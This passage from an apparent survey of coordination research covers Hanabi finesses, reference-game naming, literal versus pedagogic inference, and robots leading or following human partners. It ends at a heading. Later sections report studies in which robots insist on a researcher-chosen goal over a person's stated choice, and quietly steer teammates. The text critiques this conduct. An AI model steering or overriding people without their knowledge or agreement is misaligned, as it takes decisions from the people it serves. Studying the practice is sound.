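In their example game, Alice stands on a balcony and Bob is below, next to a lever. Pulling the lever releases either a trampoline, which would let Alice jump down safely, or a tiger, which would eat Bob. Only Alice can see which it is. If the baseline is for Alice to stay put and Bob not to pull the lever, neither can do better by changing only their own action. But if Alice jumps, Bob can infer that the lever releases the trampoline, since she would not have jumped otherwise, and pull it.

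Standard training rarely finds this plan. It emerged in 2 of 20 training runs with one common algorithm and in none of 24 with another. Hu and colleagues wrote a planning algorithm, IMPROVISED, that looks for such pairs of actions directly. It chooses

(*a*₁\*, *a*₂\*) = argmax E[max(*q*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂), *q*(*s*₁))],

where *s*₁ is what Alice might know, *q*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂) is the expected score if she does *a*₁ and Bob responds with *a*₂, and *q*(*s*₁) is the expected score under the baseline. The inner maximum is there because Alice will deviate only when it helps. Both players can do this calculation separately and get the same answer, because it averages over everything Alice might know. If two responses are equally good, Bob can't tell which one she wants, so the full algorithm has Alice assume that he will choose between them at random. That makes her avoid ambiguous signals.

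Expert Hanabi players use a self-explaining deviation called a finesse, which takes three players. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, Cara holds the red 3, and Ben has just drawn the red 2 but doesn't know it. Anna gives Cara a hint that normally means "play this card". Ben can see that playing the red 3 now would lose a life. He reasons that Anna would have given this hint only if his new card were the red 2, so he plays it, and Cara can then play her 3.

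Hu and colleagues tested IMPROVISED in 200 positions where a finesse would work, with a baseline policy that imitates human players. One version made 51 finesses and another made 62, compared with 15 for an existing search method that changes only one player's action at a time and none for the baseline. Over full games, IMPROVISED raised the average score from 17.8 to 23.54, partly through other deviations that the researchers say may be hard for people to interpret.

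All the players in these tests used the same algorithm and the same baseline, which an agent cannot assume of a stranger. The finesse also fails if Cara doesn't take the hint as an instruction to play. When the researchers forced the first two moves, the player trained on human games completed the finesse 86 per cent of the time, but three kinds of agent trained without human data did so only 32 to 43 per cent of the time. A self-explaining deviation therefore builds on a convention that the partners already share and can't replace one. A misunderstood deviation can also do serious harm. If reaching the ground is worth 1 and a fall is worth −10, Alice should jump only if she is more than about 91 per cent sure that Bob will understand.

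### How people build shared names

Partners without a shared code can build one as they communicate. In a common experiment, one person repeatedly describes the same abstract figures so that a partner can pick each one out of a set. In an example from 1964, a speaker first described a figure as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand, and eventually called it just "martini".

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, had strangers play a game through a chat box in which a speaker described a figure and a listener picked it out. They analysed 83 pairs. Each pair went through the same 12 figures six times, and the descriptions got shorter, usually because speakers dropped a whole phrase at once. How much speakers shortened a description depended on whether their partner had picked the right figure the last time. In the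 first round, 75 per cent of listeners sent at least one message, and about half of all listeners' messages contained a question mark. In the last round, 4 per cent of listeners sent anything.

Different pairs settled on different names and kept them, so the names were largely arbitrary conventions. But pairs were more likely to keep a word that had initially applied to only one of the figures.

The early descriptions are long partly because speakers do not yet know which words will work. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, show how extra words reduce the risk of misleading the listener. Suppose a speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the right object to the listener and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the wrong one. If the speaker uses both, they both point to the wrong object only 20 per cent of the time and to the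 right one 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise they contradict each other and the listener learns nothing. As the listener keeps choosing correctly, the speaker becomes surer of each word, and the second is no longer worth the effort.

### What carries over to a new partner

In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. They evidently didn't expect the newcomer to know the names they had agreed on with the first listener. But if people always started over with each new partner, a community would never come to share any names.

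Hawkins and colleagues explain both facts with a hierarchical model. The speaker has beliefs about what words mean to each partner *k*, written φ_k, and beliefs about what they tend to mean in the community, written Θ. After observing the data *D*_k from partner *k*, the speaker updates both:

P(φ_k, Θ | *D*_k) ∝ P(*D*_k | φ_k) P(φ_k | Θ) P(Θ).

For example, a speaker might not know what share of the community would understand "martini" as the name of a certain figure, and might consider every share from none to all equally likely. The first partner then has a 50 per cent chance of understanding. If that partner does, the chance for the next stranger rises to 67 per cent. It rises to 75 per cent after two partners have understood, and to 80 per cent after three. Ten successes with the first partner alone would still leave the chance for the next stranger at 67 per cent, because they are all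 evidence about the same person.

Hawkins and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with two simpler ones in simulations with groups of four agents. When agents kept one set of beliefs for all partners, they carried old names into new pairs, and agreement within a pair dropped from 99 to 85 per cent after a change of partner. When agents learned about each partner separately, agreement across the group stayed near chance. The hierarchical model gradually brought the group to agreement without reducing agreement within pairs.

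The researchers then had 92 people play in groups of four, each person pairing with the other three in turn. The model predicts that speakers will go back to longer descriptions with each new partner, but that these opening descriptions will get shorter from one partner to the next. People did shorten their descriptions with each partner, and Hawkins and colleagues present the experiment as support for gradual transfer to strangers. An earlier study found a similar pattern when people drew pictures for one another in groups of eight, but it had only four groups.

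An agent that has learned one person's shorthand should be cautious about using it with someone new, and less cautious once it finds that several people share it.

### Getting more from words than they state

Hawkins and colleagues build on the rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It starts with an imaginary listener, *L*₀, who reads literally and considers every object that fits the words equally likely. A speaker, *S*₁, chooses words that would lead this listener to the right object without costing too much effort. The actual listener, *L*₁, then works backwards from the words to what such a speaker probably meant:

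*S*₁(words | object) ∝ exp(α[log *L*₀(object | words) − cost]),

*L*₁(object | words) ∝ *S*₁(words | object) × P(object).

The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best words. Suppose a robot can pass either of two blue plates, one of which has a chip in it, and the person can say "the blue one" or "the chipped one" with equal effort. The person says "the blue one". Taken literally, that could equally mean either plate. But with α = 1, a person who wants the chipped plate says "the chipped one" two-thirds of the time and "the blue one" otherwise, while a person who wants the undamaged plate always says "the blue one". The robot is therefore 75 per cent sure that the person wants the undamaged plate. With α = 4, this rises to 94 per cent.

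A Hanabi player uses the same kind of reasoning to conclude from "green" that a card is playable. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that the speaker chose the word for what it would tell the listener. A person who said "blue" because it was the first word that came to mind might want either plate.

### Why a literal reading is the safer mistake

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it does more harm to take a teacher's actions literally or to look for a lesson in the actions of someone who is just doing the task. In their example, a robot knows that it may go on the pavement and watches a person walk to try to learn whether it may also go on the grass.

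If the grass is allowed, a person who acts literally is equally likely to take either route, while a person who wants to teach the robot will always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is acting literally, it puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that the grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person just preferred the pavement.

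Milli and Dragan prove a general result for common-payoff games, in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff. Let *U*(*H*, *R*) be that payoff when the person follows policy *H* and the robot follows policy *R*. They define four policies:

- *H*₀ is the literal person, who just does the task.
- *R*₀ is the literal robot, whose policy is a best response to *H*₀.
- *H*₁ is the teaching person, who does at least as well with *R*₀ as *H*₀ does.
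- *R*₁ is the robot that expects teaching, whose policy is a best response to *H*₁.

The proof takes three steps:

1. *R*₁ is a best response to *H*₁, so *U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀).
2. *H*₁ does at least as well as *H*₀ with the literal robot, so *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀).
3. *R*₀ is a best response to *H*₀, so *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁).

It follows that *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁), so reading a teacher literally is never worse than reading a literal person as a teacher. The person need not be perfectly rational, as long as teaching is no worse than acting literally. The proof also works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, so reading one level too deeply is never better than reading one level too shallowly.

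The theorem doesn't imply that a robot should always read literally. Suppose the robot on the lawn can fence off the grass. Fencing it off earns 1 if the grass is forbidden and loses 3 if it is allowed, while leaving it open earns 0. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | Person is teaching | Person acts literally |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot expects teaching** | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| **Robot reads literally** | 0 | 0 |

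The literal robot has the better worst case, so it is the maximin choice. But the robot that expects teaching has a higher average payoff if the person is teaching more than a third of the time. It also has the smaller maximum regret, 0.25 compared with 0.5.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on recordings of 60 people moving around a small grid. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some people earned points only for their own route. The rest also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. The robots had to guess the rules from each person's route.

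As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The robot that expected teaching had done much better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The literal robot still did not do better, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

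Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not help. People would take some routes under only one set of rules, so seeing one of those routes is enough to identify the rules. A model can score much better by predicting how often people take those routes, but the robot needs help only with the ambiguous ones. Milli and Dragan construct a small case in which one model predicts actions four times as well as another but is worse for inferring the goal behind them.

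### The convention gap

Hanabi players have much more practice at reading each other. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare how often they fail with how often they would be expected to fail if hints meant only what they state. For each card that someone plays, the researchers calculate the literal failure probability. They consider every hand that fits the hints and the cards the player can see, and weight each by the number of ways the shuffle could have produced it. The convention gap is

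average literal failure probability − actual failure rate.

In their example, hints show that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. Given the cards the player can see, this card could be any of eight: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players failed on only one such play in eight, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

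Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. As a check, they simulated about two million plays that met all three conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points.

They then applied the measure to 425 games between people on a public website, about 2,000 games that people had played with one of three AI agents, and 4,900 simulated games between agents that follow hand-written rules.

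| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Simulated AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI pairs' gap is small mainly because they took few risks. In 82 per cent of their plays, the card was certain to be playable on a literal reading, compared with 42 per cent in human pairs. The AI players were simple rule-based programs, so the figure is weak evidence of what trained agents can do.

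People's results depended strongly on which of three AI agents they were partnered with. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer chooses them only to add information.

| AI partner | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

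Going by what the hints literally said, people took similar risks with all three agents, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same people's games with different agents. When someone played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed 31 per cent of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8 per cent if it came from either of the others. People may have been taking Outer's hints as instructions to play, as they would with a human partner.

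Fukushima and colleagues also measured the gap for off-belief learning agents. These agents learn to interpret past actions literally at level 1 and to infer more from them at each higher level.

| Level | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
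| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The higher-level agents played cards that a literal reader would have thought riskier, yet they failed less often than the level 1 agent. Each level had only one trained agent, but this pattern is what we would expect if the extra inferences were correct.

### What else can produce a gap

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap that persists over many games means that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in a way that the hints' literal content does not capture. This does not establish a shared convention. The partner may like to hint at playable cards, and the player may habitually play whatever the last hint pointed to. In one simulation, such a pair had a gap of +15.5 points without any agreement or reasoning about each other. A player could also have learned a partner's habits from experience without the partner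 knowing.

In the games between people, players may have used unrecorded information, such as chat or how long a partner took to move. Those players are also not typical, because the website's community publishes its own system of conventions. In the games with AI, two of the 228 people made more than half of the plays, although the gap is still +14.6 points when each person is weighted equally.

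A gap near zero is just as hard to interpret. A player that plays only cards it is certain will succeed will have a gap of zero, even if its partner's hints carry a lot of extra meaning. Opposite errors can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 partner, its gap was +0.1 points overall, but −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to and +2.5 on cards that one hint had pointed to. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15 per cent of the time, while Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never failed, because they rarely took risks.

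The cards that people chose not to play show more directly what a literal reader misses. On turns when someone in a human pair played a card, the card least likely to fail on a literal reading would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time. The cards that people actually played looked slightly riskier on that reading but failed only 5.3 per cent of the time. A careful literal reader might not have played a card on some of those turns, but would then have given up points that the human pairs scored.

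### How much to read into a signal

Milli and Dragan's theorem and the Hanabi results are compatible. A literal reading limits the damage when the reader's theory of the partner is wrong, as it was for the robot that expected teaching. But when the theory is right, as it usually is between people who have learned the same Hanabi conventions, a literal reading misses much of what experienced partners communicate. The theorem's guarantee covers only people who act literally or teach a literal reader, not someone who uses a different code altogether.

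The choice therefore depends on how sure the reader is of the convention and how much harm a misreading would do. Suppose the card has a 3/8 chance of being playable, as before, and the partner may follow a convention of pointing only to playable cards. If *c* is the reader's confidence, after the hint, that the partner follows it, the card is playable with probability *c* + 3(1 − *c*)/8. A player with lives to spare might accept an 80 per cent chance of success, which requires *c* to be at least 0.68. A player on the last life might want 95 per cent, which requires *c* to be at least 0.92.

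The reader can gain this confidence without taking the risk, by reading hints literally at first and checking later whether the cards the partner pointed to were playable at the time. Suppose that *c* starts at 0.5, and that a partner who doesn't follow the convention would still point to a playable card three times in eight. One playable card then raises *c* to 0.73, two raise it to 0.88 and three to 0.95. A single unplayable card would rule the convention out, or make it much less likely if partners sometimes make mistakes.

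Speakers who do not know their listener start with long, explicit descriptions, so taking them literally loses little in the first exchanges. It loses more as the pair shorten their messages, because the short names they end up with often make no sense even to other people who missed the earlier rounds.

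## Leading a partner or following them

An agent that has identified its partner's convention usually only needs to follow it. But the partner may be trying to follow the agent, and then both may switch at the same time and fail to coordinate again, like two people who step the same way in a corridor. The partner's convention may also be a poor one, so that following it means missing the rewards of a better one. In either case, the pair may do better if one of them leads.

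### Two learners

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed how two players can best coordinate when they want the same outcome, play the same game repeatedly and share no labels for their options. Suppose there are two options and the players have just picked different ones. Nothing distinguishes the players, so any fixed rule, such as "switch" or "stay", applies to both and they pick different options again. Their best plan is to choose at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average, and then treat the match as a precedent. This is the coin-tossing rule that Alice could use when she did not know whether Bob adapts.

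Coordination is easier with three options. If two players pick different options in the first round, exactly one is left unused, and both can move to it, so they match by the second round at the latest.

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, point out that this three-option plan is the single best one, so each player can work it out alone. With two options, players who have matched can do equally well by repeating their choices or by alternating, the same tie that Treutlein and colleagues found in trained agents. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention, such as "repeat what worked", before they can reliably form a new one.

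They also describe a stand-off in which two players keep choosing different options because each expects the other to switch in the next round. Bayes' rule may not end it. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is two-thirds likely to switch to her option in each round, and has not considered that he might never switch. However long he keeps to his option, she still expects him to switch next time, so she waits. If she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that he will never switch, four failures are enough to make her switch to his option. But if Bob reasons in the same way, he switches to hers in the same round, and they choose different options again.

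People do not always find the best plan, even when there is only one. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000), Blume and Gneezy found laboratory evidence of optimal learning when they kept the task simple and limited what the players could see. Irrelevant information or a more complex task could prevent it.

A later experiment, reported in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010), separates two possible reasons. Two players each picked a sector of a disc and earned money if they picked the same one. The disc had five equal sectors, two black and three white. In one version, a single white sector lay between the two black ones. The experimenters turned and flipped the disc at random between players, so this was the only sector both players could be sure of identifying.

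Only 23 of 60 people (38 per cent) picked the distinctive sector on their first try with a partner. Another 30 people played alone, trying to pick the same sector twice, and 18 of them (60 per cent) chose the distinctive one both times. Some people evidently missed the solution, while others probably saw it but doubted that a partner would. An agent trained with Other-Play would choose the distinctive sector, so it would have matched only 23 of the 60 people with partners on their first try.

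Players could lead more effectively if they could show that they understood the game. In another version, one player could either play the disc game or take a different option with an expected payoff at least as high as guessing between the black sectors. Choosing the disc game therefore suggested that the player had seen a better way to play than guessing. When both players knew who had this choice, 45 of the 77 partners (58 per cent) picked the distinctive sector.

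### Leading a partner who responds to recent play

Some partners are easier to lead because they respond predictably to the agent. Peter Stone and colleagues studied how to lead a teammate who always chooses the best response to the agent's recent actions. The agent can accept a lower reward for a few rounds to bring the teammate to a better joint action.

Both players receive the payoff shown in the table below. They have been playing A, and the partner always chooses the best response to the agent's last action.

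| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | −10 | 3 | 10 |

The pair earn 4 a round at A and would earn 10 a round at C. If the agent goes straight to C, the partner is still playing A, so the pair lose 10. The partner then switches to C, and they earn 10 in every later round. The agent can instead play B first. The pair earn 2 in that round, and the partner switches to B. The agent then plays C, which earns 3, and the partner switches to C. Over the first three rounds, the direct route earns 10, staying at A earns 12 and the route through B earns 15. The agent should therefore lead the partner through B if at least three rounds remain, and otherwise stay at A.

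Leading takes longer if the partner has a longer memory. If the partner responds to the agent's last ten actions, weighted equally, the agent has to play C twice before the partner switches directly to C. If the partner counts the agent's whole history, a method called fictitious play, the number of rounds this takes depends on how long the pair have been playing A.

| Earlier rounds at A | Rounds at C before the partner follows | Later rounds needed to recover the loss |
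|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | 21 | 49 |

An agent that intends to lead such a partner should therefore start early, before the old convention has become established.

People sometimes lead in this way without instruction. In *Convergence* (2012), Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues had pairs of students play three-action games for 20 rounds. In each round, the students chose an action and predicted their partner's action, earning more for accurate predictions. Many repeatedly chose their part of the game's one stable pair of actions, even though another action would have paid them more if their predictions were right. The researchers call these players teachers because they accepted a lower payoff to change what their partner expected.

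In one pair, the teacher chose this action in seven of the first eight rounds. The partner joined in from the ninth round, and the pair coordinated for the rest of the game. About half of all pairs in the main experiment succeeded. In many of the others, one player tried to teach and then gave up. Hyndman and colleagues suggest that teachers at first expect a quick learner and stop once the partner proves too slow. Pairs succeeded less often when the researchers added a fourth action, changed partners every round or hid the other player's payoffs.

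These games had only one stable solution in which neither player randomised, so the teachers did not have to decide what to teach. The researchers also examined data from games with several such solutions. When one solution was better for both players, people taught that one, and did so more often when the gain was large and the short-term loss was small. When the players preferred different solutions, each tried to teach their own favourite, and coordination seemed to take longer. An agent that always insists on leading would have the same problem with a person who also insists on leading.

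### Why no learner can handle every adaptive partner

An agent can plan a route to C only if it knows something about how its partner adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that without such knowledge, no learning algorithm can succeed with every adaptive partner. In their setting, Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, and the game never ends. They compare her average payoff with what she would have earned by playing the best single action throughout.

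This comparison is too demanding if Bob never forgives a mistake. For example, he might cooperate only if Alice has always played her first action, or only if she has always played her second. If she tries the wrong one, she permanently loses his cooperation. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a forgiving Bob, meaning that if Alice commits to an action from now on, her long-run average payoff will be the same as if she had played it from the beginning, whatever she has done so far.

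Even this is not enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each pull one of ten levers in every round and earn 1 point for a match. If Alice's algorithm always settles on one lever eventually, Bob can pull levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her whenever she pulls the lever she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. Alice will usually have settled on a different lever, where she averages 0.1 points a round and has no sign that another lever would earn her 1.

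If Alice's algorithm never stops experimenting, a different Bob can defeat it. He pulls levers at random until she has stayed with one lever for longer than her algorithm is likely to stay, then matches her for as long as she keeps pulling it. Committing to any lever would have earned her 1 point a round in the long run, but she nearly always switches too soon.

Alice could use an algorithm that sometimes settles and sometimes keeps experimenting. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any algorithm in a game with *N* options, there is a forgiving Bob with whom Alice's average falls short by at least

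½[(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten levers, the shortfall is about 0.32 points a round.

The result rules out a guarantee for every possible partner, but an algorithm may still do well with most people. Each of these Bobs uses detailed knowledge of Alice's algorithm that a human partner would be unlikely to have. For some algorithms, Bob's strategy requires calculations that no computer could complete. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every forgiving partner whose strategy is also computable.

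Existing algorithms do have guarantees if Alice can judge any action within a fixed number of rounds, whatever has happened before. This condition holds if her partner remembers only Alice's last few actions, but not if the partner counts her whole history. In that second case, with the payoffs in the table above, a trial of C needs 5 rounds after 20 rounds at A, but 201 rounds after 1,000.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two other assumptions that might make a guarantee possible. The first is that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to. He would use the simplest of the strategies that do best given his beliefs about Alice, so he would not prepare an elaborate punishment for an action he is sure she will never take. The second is that Bob's reasoning about Alice has limited depth. A player at the lowest level never adapts, a player at the next level adapts to partners who don't, and so on.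 ConventionPlay trains agents against a similar series of levels. Loftin and Oliehoek do not prove that either assumption is sufficient, and they leave designing algorithms that use them to future work.

### Estimating whether a person will switch

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler model of the person, in which the main unknown is their adaptability, α. The model assumes that whenever the person sees the robot following a different plan, they switch to that plan with probability α and otherwise keep to their own. It also assumes that they consider only the robot's last few actions. The robot learns α from how the person responds, guides a willing person towards the plan it rates higher, and generally follows a stubborn person.

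For example, suppose the robot considers five values of α equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that the person will switch. If the person clearly sees the robot's plan and keeps to their own, the robot uses Bayes' rule to lower its estimate for next time to 25 per cent. A second refusal lowers the estimate to 17 per cent, and a third lowers it to 12 per cent.

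The robot must also estimate the person's plan, because a joystick movement may be accidental or fit more than one goal. It therefore tracks the probability of every combination of plan and adaptability. It also estimates how clear its own plan is to the person. If it moves straight ahead between two bottles, the person cannot yet tell which bottle it is heading for, so they have nothing to adapt to.

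When a person and a robot carry a table together, the robot has a reason to give way, because the table does not move if they push in opposite directions with equal force. With a joystick-controlled arm, only the robot's movements affect the task, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore penalize the robot for every step on which it seems to be pursuing a different goal from the person's.

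In their experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement lost 0.32. When the robot is far from both bottles, insisting for one more step is worthwhile only if the person is more than about 32 per cent likely to switch. With the five equally likely values above, the robot would insist once and give way after the first clear refusal. But if it is already within three steps of the better bottle, the remaining penalty is less than the 1 point it would gain, so it should carry on even if the person will never agree. In the simulations, some completely stubborn users started by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot recognised that they were stubborn, it was close enough to its preferred bottle to continue.

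Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people, who used a joystick to guide a robotic arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. Each person first said which bottle they wanted the robot to take, and the researchers then defined the other bottle as the better one. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale.

| Robot's behaviour | People | Reached the "better" bottle at least once | Trust |
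|---|---|---|---|
| Always insists | 18 | 18 | Lowest |
| Estimates willingness to switch | 16 | 12 | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always follows | 17 | 2 | Highest |

Nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot were still guiding it to the better bottle on their last attempt. Teams with this robot scored significantly higher than teams whose robot always followed, and significantly lower than teams whose robot always insisted. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the insistent one. They did not trust it significantly more or less than the robot that always followed, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

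Some of the difference in trust between the insistent robot's group and the other two groups may be due to a warning. The researchers told people in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not report giving this warning to people with the insistent robot, even though it was the one most likely to ignore them.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises this experiment along with others on carrying a table and on a person and a robot moving around each other. In the table-carrying task, the person may prefer to turn the table the opposite way from the robot. The robot starts by treating every level of adaptability in the person as equally likely, then uses the person's reactions to decide whether to guide or follow. The researchers report that in all three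 settings, teams performed significantly better with a robot that estimated adaptability than with one that only followed, and people trusted the two about equally.

In the model, a person's adaptability stays the same throughout a task. So a person who gives way once because they are distracted, or refuses once because they have not understood, may mislead the robot about how they will respond later. The model also treats all refusals as stubbornness, although a person may refuse because they know something the robot does not.

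### Steering a team

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) presents a three-stage method called Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS). The agent learns to steer towards ways of working together that have scored well before, without estimating each person's adaptability.

The researchers first train five teams of agents in *Overcooked*. An agent earns the game's usual rewards, plus a bonus for an action that makes a teammate more likely to do something useful within the next four steps. For example, putting an onion within a teammate's reach may lead the teammate to carry it to a pot. A second bonus, for unusual actions, encourages the five teams to play differently.

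They then train a neural network to recognise which team it is watching from 20 steps of play. With a new group, the network gives a probability *p*(*m*) that the group's recent play came from each known team *m*. Each team also has a quality score *S*(*m*) between 0 and 1, based on its past results. Together these give an estimate of how promising the group's current way of playing is:

*Q* = Σ *p*(*m*) *S*(*m*).

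In the last stage, the agent practises with members of these teams and earns a bonus whenever *Q* rises over the next ten steps. Suppose there are only two known teams, with scores of 1 and 0.2. If the group's play is equally likely to be either team's, *Q* is 0.6. If the agent then acts in a way that makes the play 80 per cent likely to be the better team's, *Q* rises to 0.84. The bonus is half the increase, or 0.12. The agent is not penalised for going against what a teammate seems to want.

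The agent's practice partners react to what happens in the kitchen, but their policies stay fixed while the agent trains. The agent can therefore learn to create situations in which a partner will do something useful. However, it does not practise with partners who learn from it over time, so testing it with people is important.

Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with one agent. A second person makes the agent's task harder because the agent can disrupt coordination the two people have already established. Everyone played 400-step games in three kitchens with each of three agents. The agents were IBTS, GAMMA and MEP, which trains with a varied population of partners. The players could not speak to each other, and the researchers told them nothing about how the agents worked.

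The researchers report significant differences in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size.

| Team and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In the Pipeline kitchen, players must pass ingredients along a chain before they can make any soup. IBTS also did well there in simulations, which supports the idea that rewarding helpful intermediate steps is most useful when the final reward takes a long time to reach. But only ten people or pairs tested each combination, and the study compared complete training methods, so the improvement may have come from the better practice teams, the steering bonus or both.

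People still trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones, and Sheng and Paleja conclude that a higher score does not by itself close that gap. They also note that their five practice teams may not include the ways of working together that people would prefer, in which case the agent has no such example to steer towards.

### Steering someone who has not agreed to it

Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that a robot should act as an equal partner instead of an assistant when it knows something the person does not, such as that a bottle is too heavy to lift safely. They argue that it should still give way to a stubborn person, mainly because people lose trust in a robot that keeps overriding them and may stop using it. The designers choose how heavily to penalise disagreement, and if they remove the penalty, the robot never gives way.

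This reasoning is most persuasive when the choice is arbitrary or the robot's information is good. If a person has no preference about which way to circle a kitchen, they lose little when the robot leads them the faster way. But the people in the bottle experiment had just said which bottle they wanted, and the other was better only because the researchers had assigned it a higher reward. In a home, someone might want the left-hand bottle first because it contains their medicine, and a robot without that information would record the person's compliance as a success.

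Trust ratings do not show whether people accept being steered, because a person can trust a robot without realising that it is trying to change their behaviour. In the bottle experiment, people could at least see the influence because the arm moved away from where they were pointing it, and only one of those who changed bottles gave a reason unrelated to the robot. In the IBTS study, players had no explanation of the agent's policy, and steering by placing an onion would be much harder to notice.

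Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a robot that may even deliberately fail at part of a task so that the person learns which actions work. This could teach the person efficiently, but they may mistake the failure for a real error and work to correct it. Warning people that the robot may disagree, as in the bottle experiment, prepares them for some resistance but does not explain the reason for it. If the robot can speak, it can give its reason and let the person decide. Nikolaidis and colleagues have begun to add verbal communication to their model.

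## How language-model agents handle a missing convention

Most of the agents described so far learned a game by playing it many times. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can start playing after reading a description of the game. It has not developed a convention for that game through practice, but its training text contains many examples of how people name, order and signal things. Two such agents might draw on these examples and arrive at the same convention, or each might settle on a different one and treat it as obvious.

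### Two kinds of agent and nine games

Hayler and colleagues tested two common ways of turning a language model into a player. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, then replies with its next move. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program that can play either role. The researchers told both kinds of agent to aim to coordinate well with independent partners.

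The nine games include Cat and Dog, its ten-round version with levers and shapes, and Brittle Bridge. In a harder ten-round game, Alice presses one of two buttons that show Bob different shapes, but neither player knows which button shows which shape. The set also includes two tiny card games, a grid of payoffs, and a repeated lever game in which the two players see the levers numbered differently.

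In the remaining game, two agents must swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one of them in the middle. The game imitates a filmed encounter between two Waymo self-driving cars that each held back to let the other through a narrow passage. Claude Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's programs would also get stuck if paired with each other. In Claude's program, the agent heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's it goes first. If Claude's agent is heading right, both agents wait. If it is heading left, both try to enter the narrow part at once, and neither can move.

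### Codes that only seem natural

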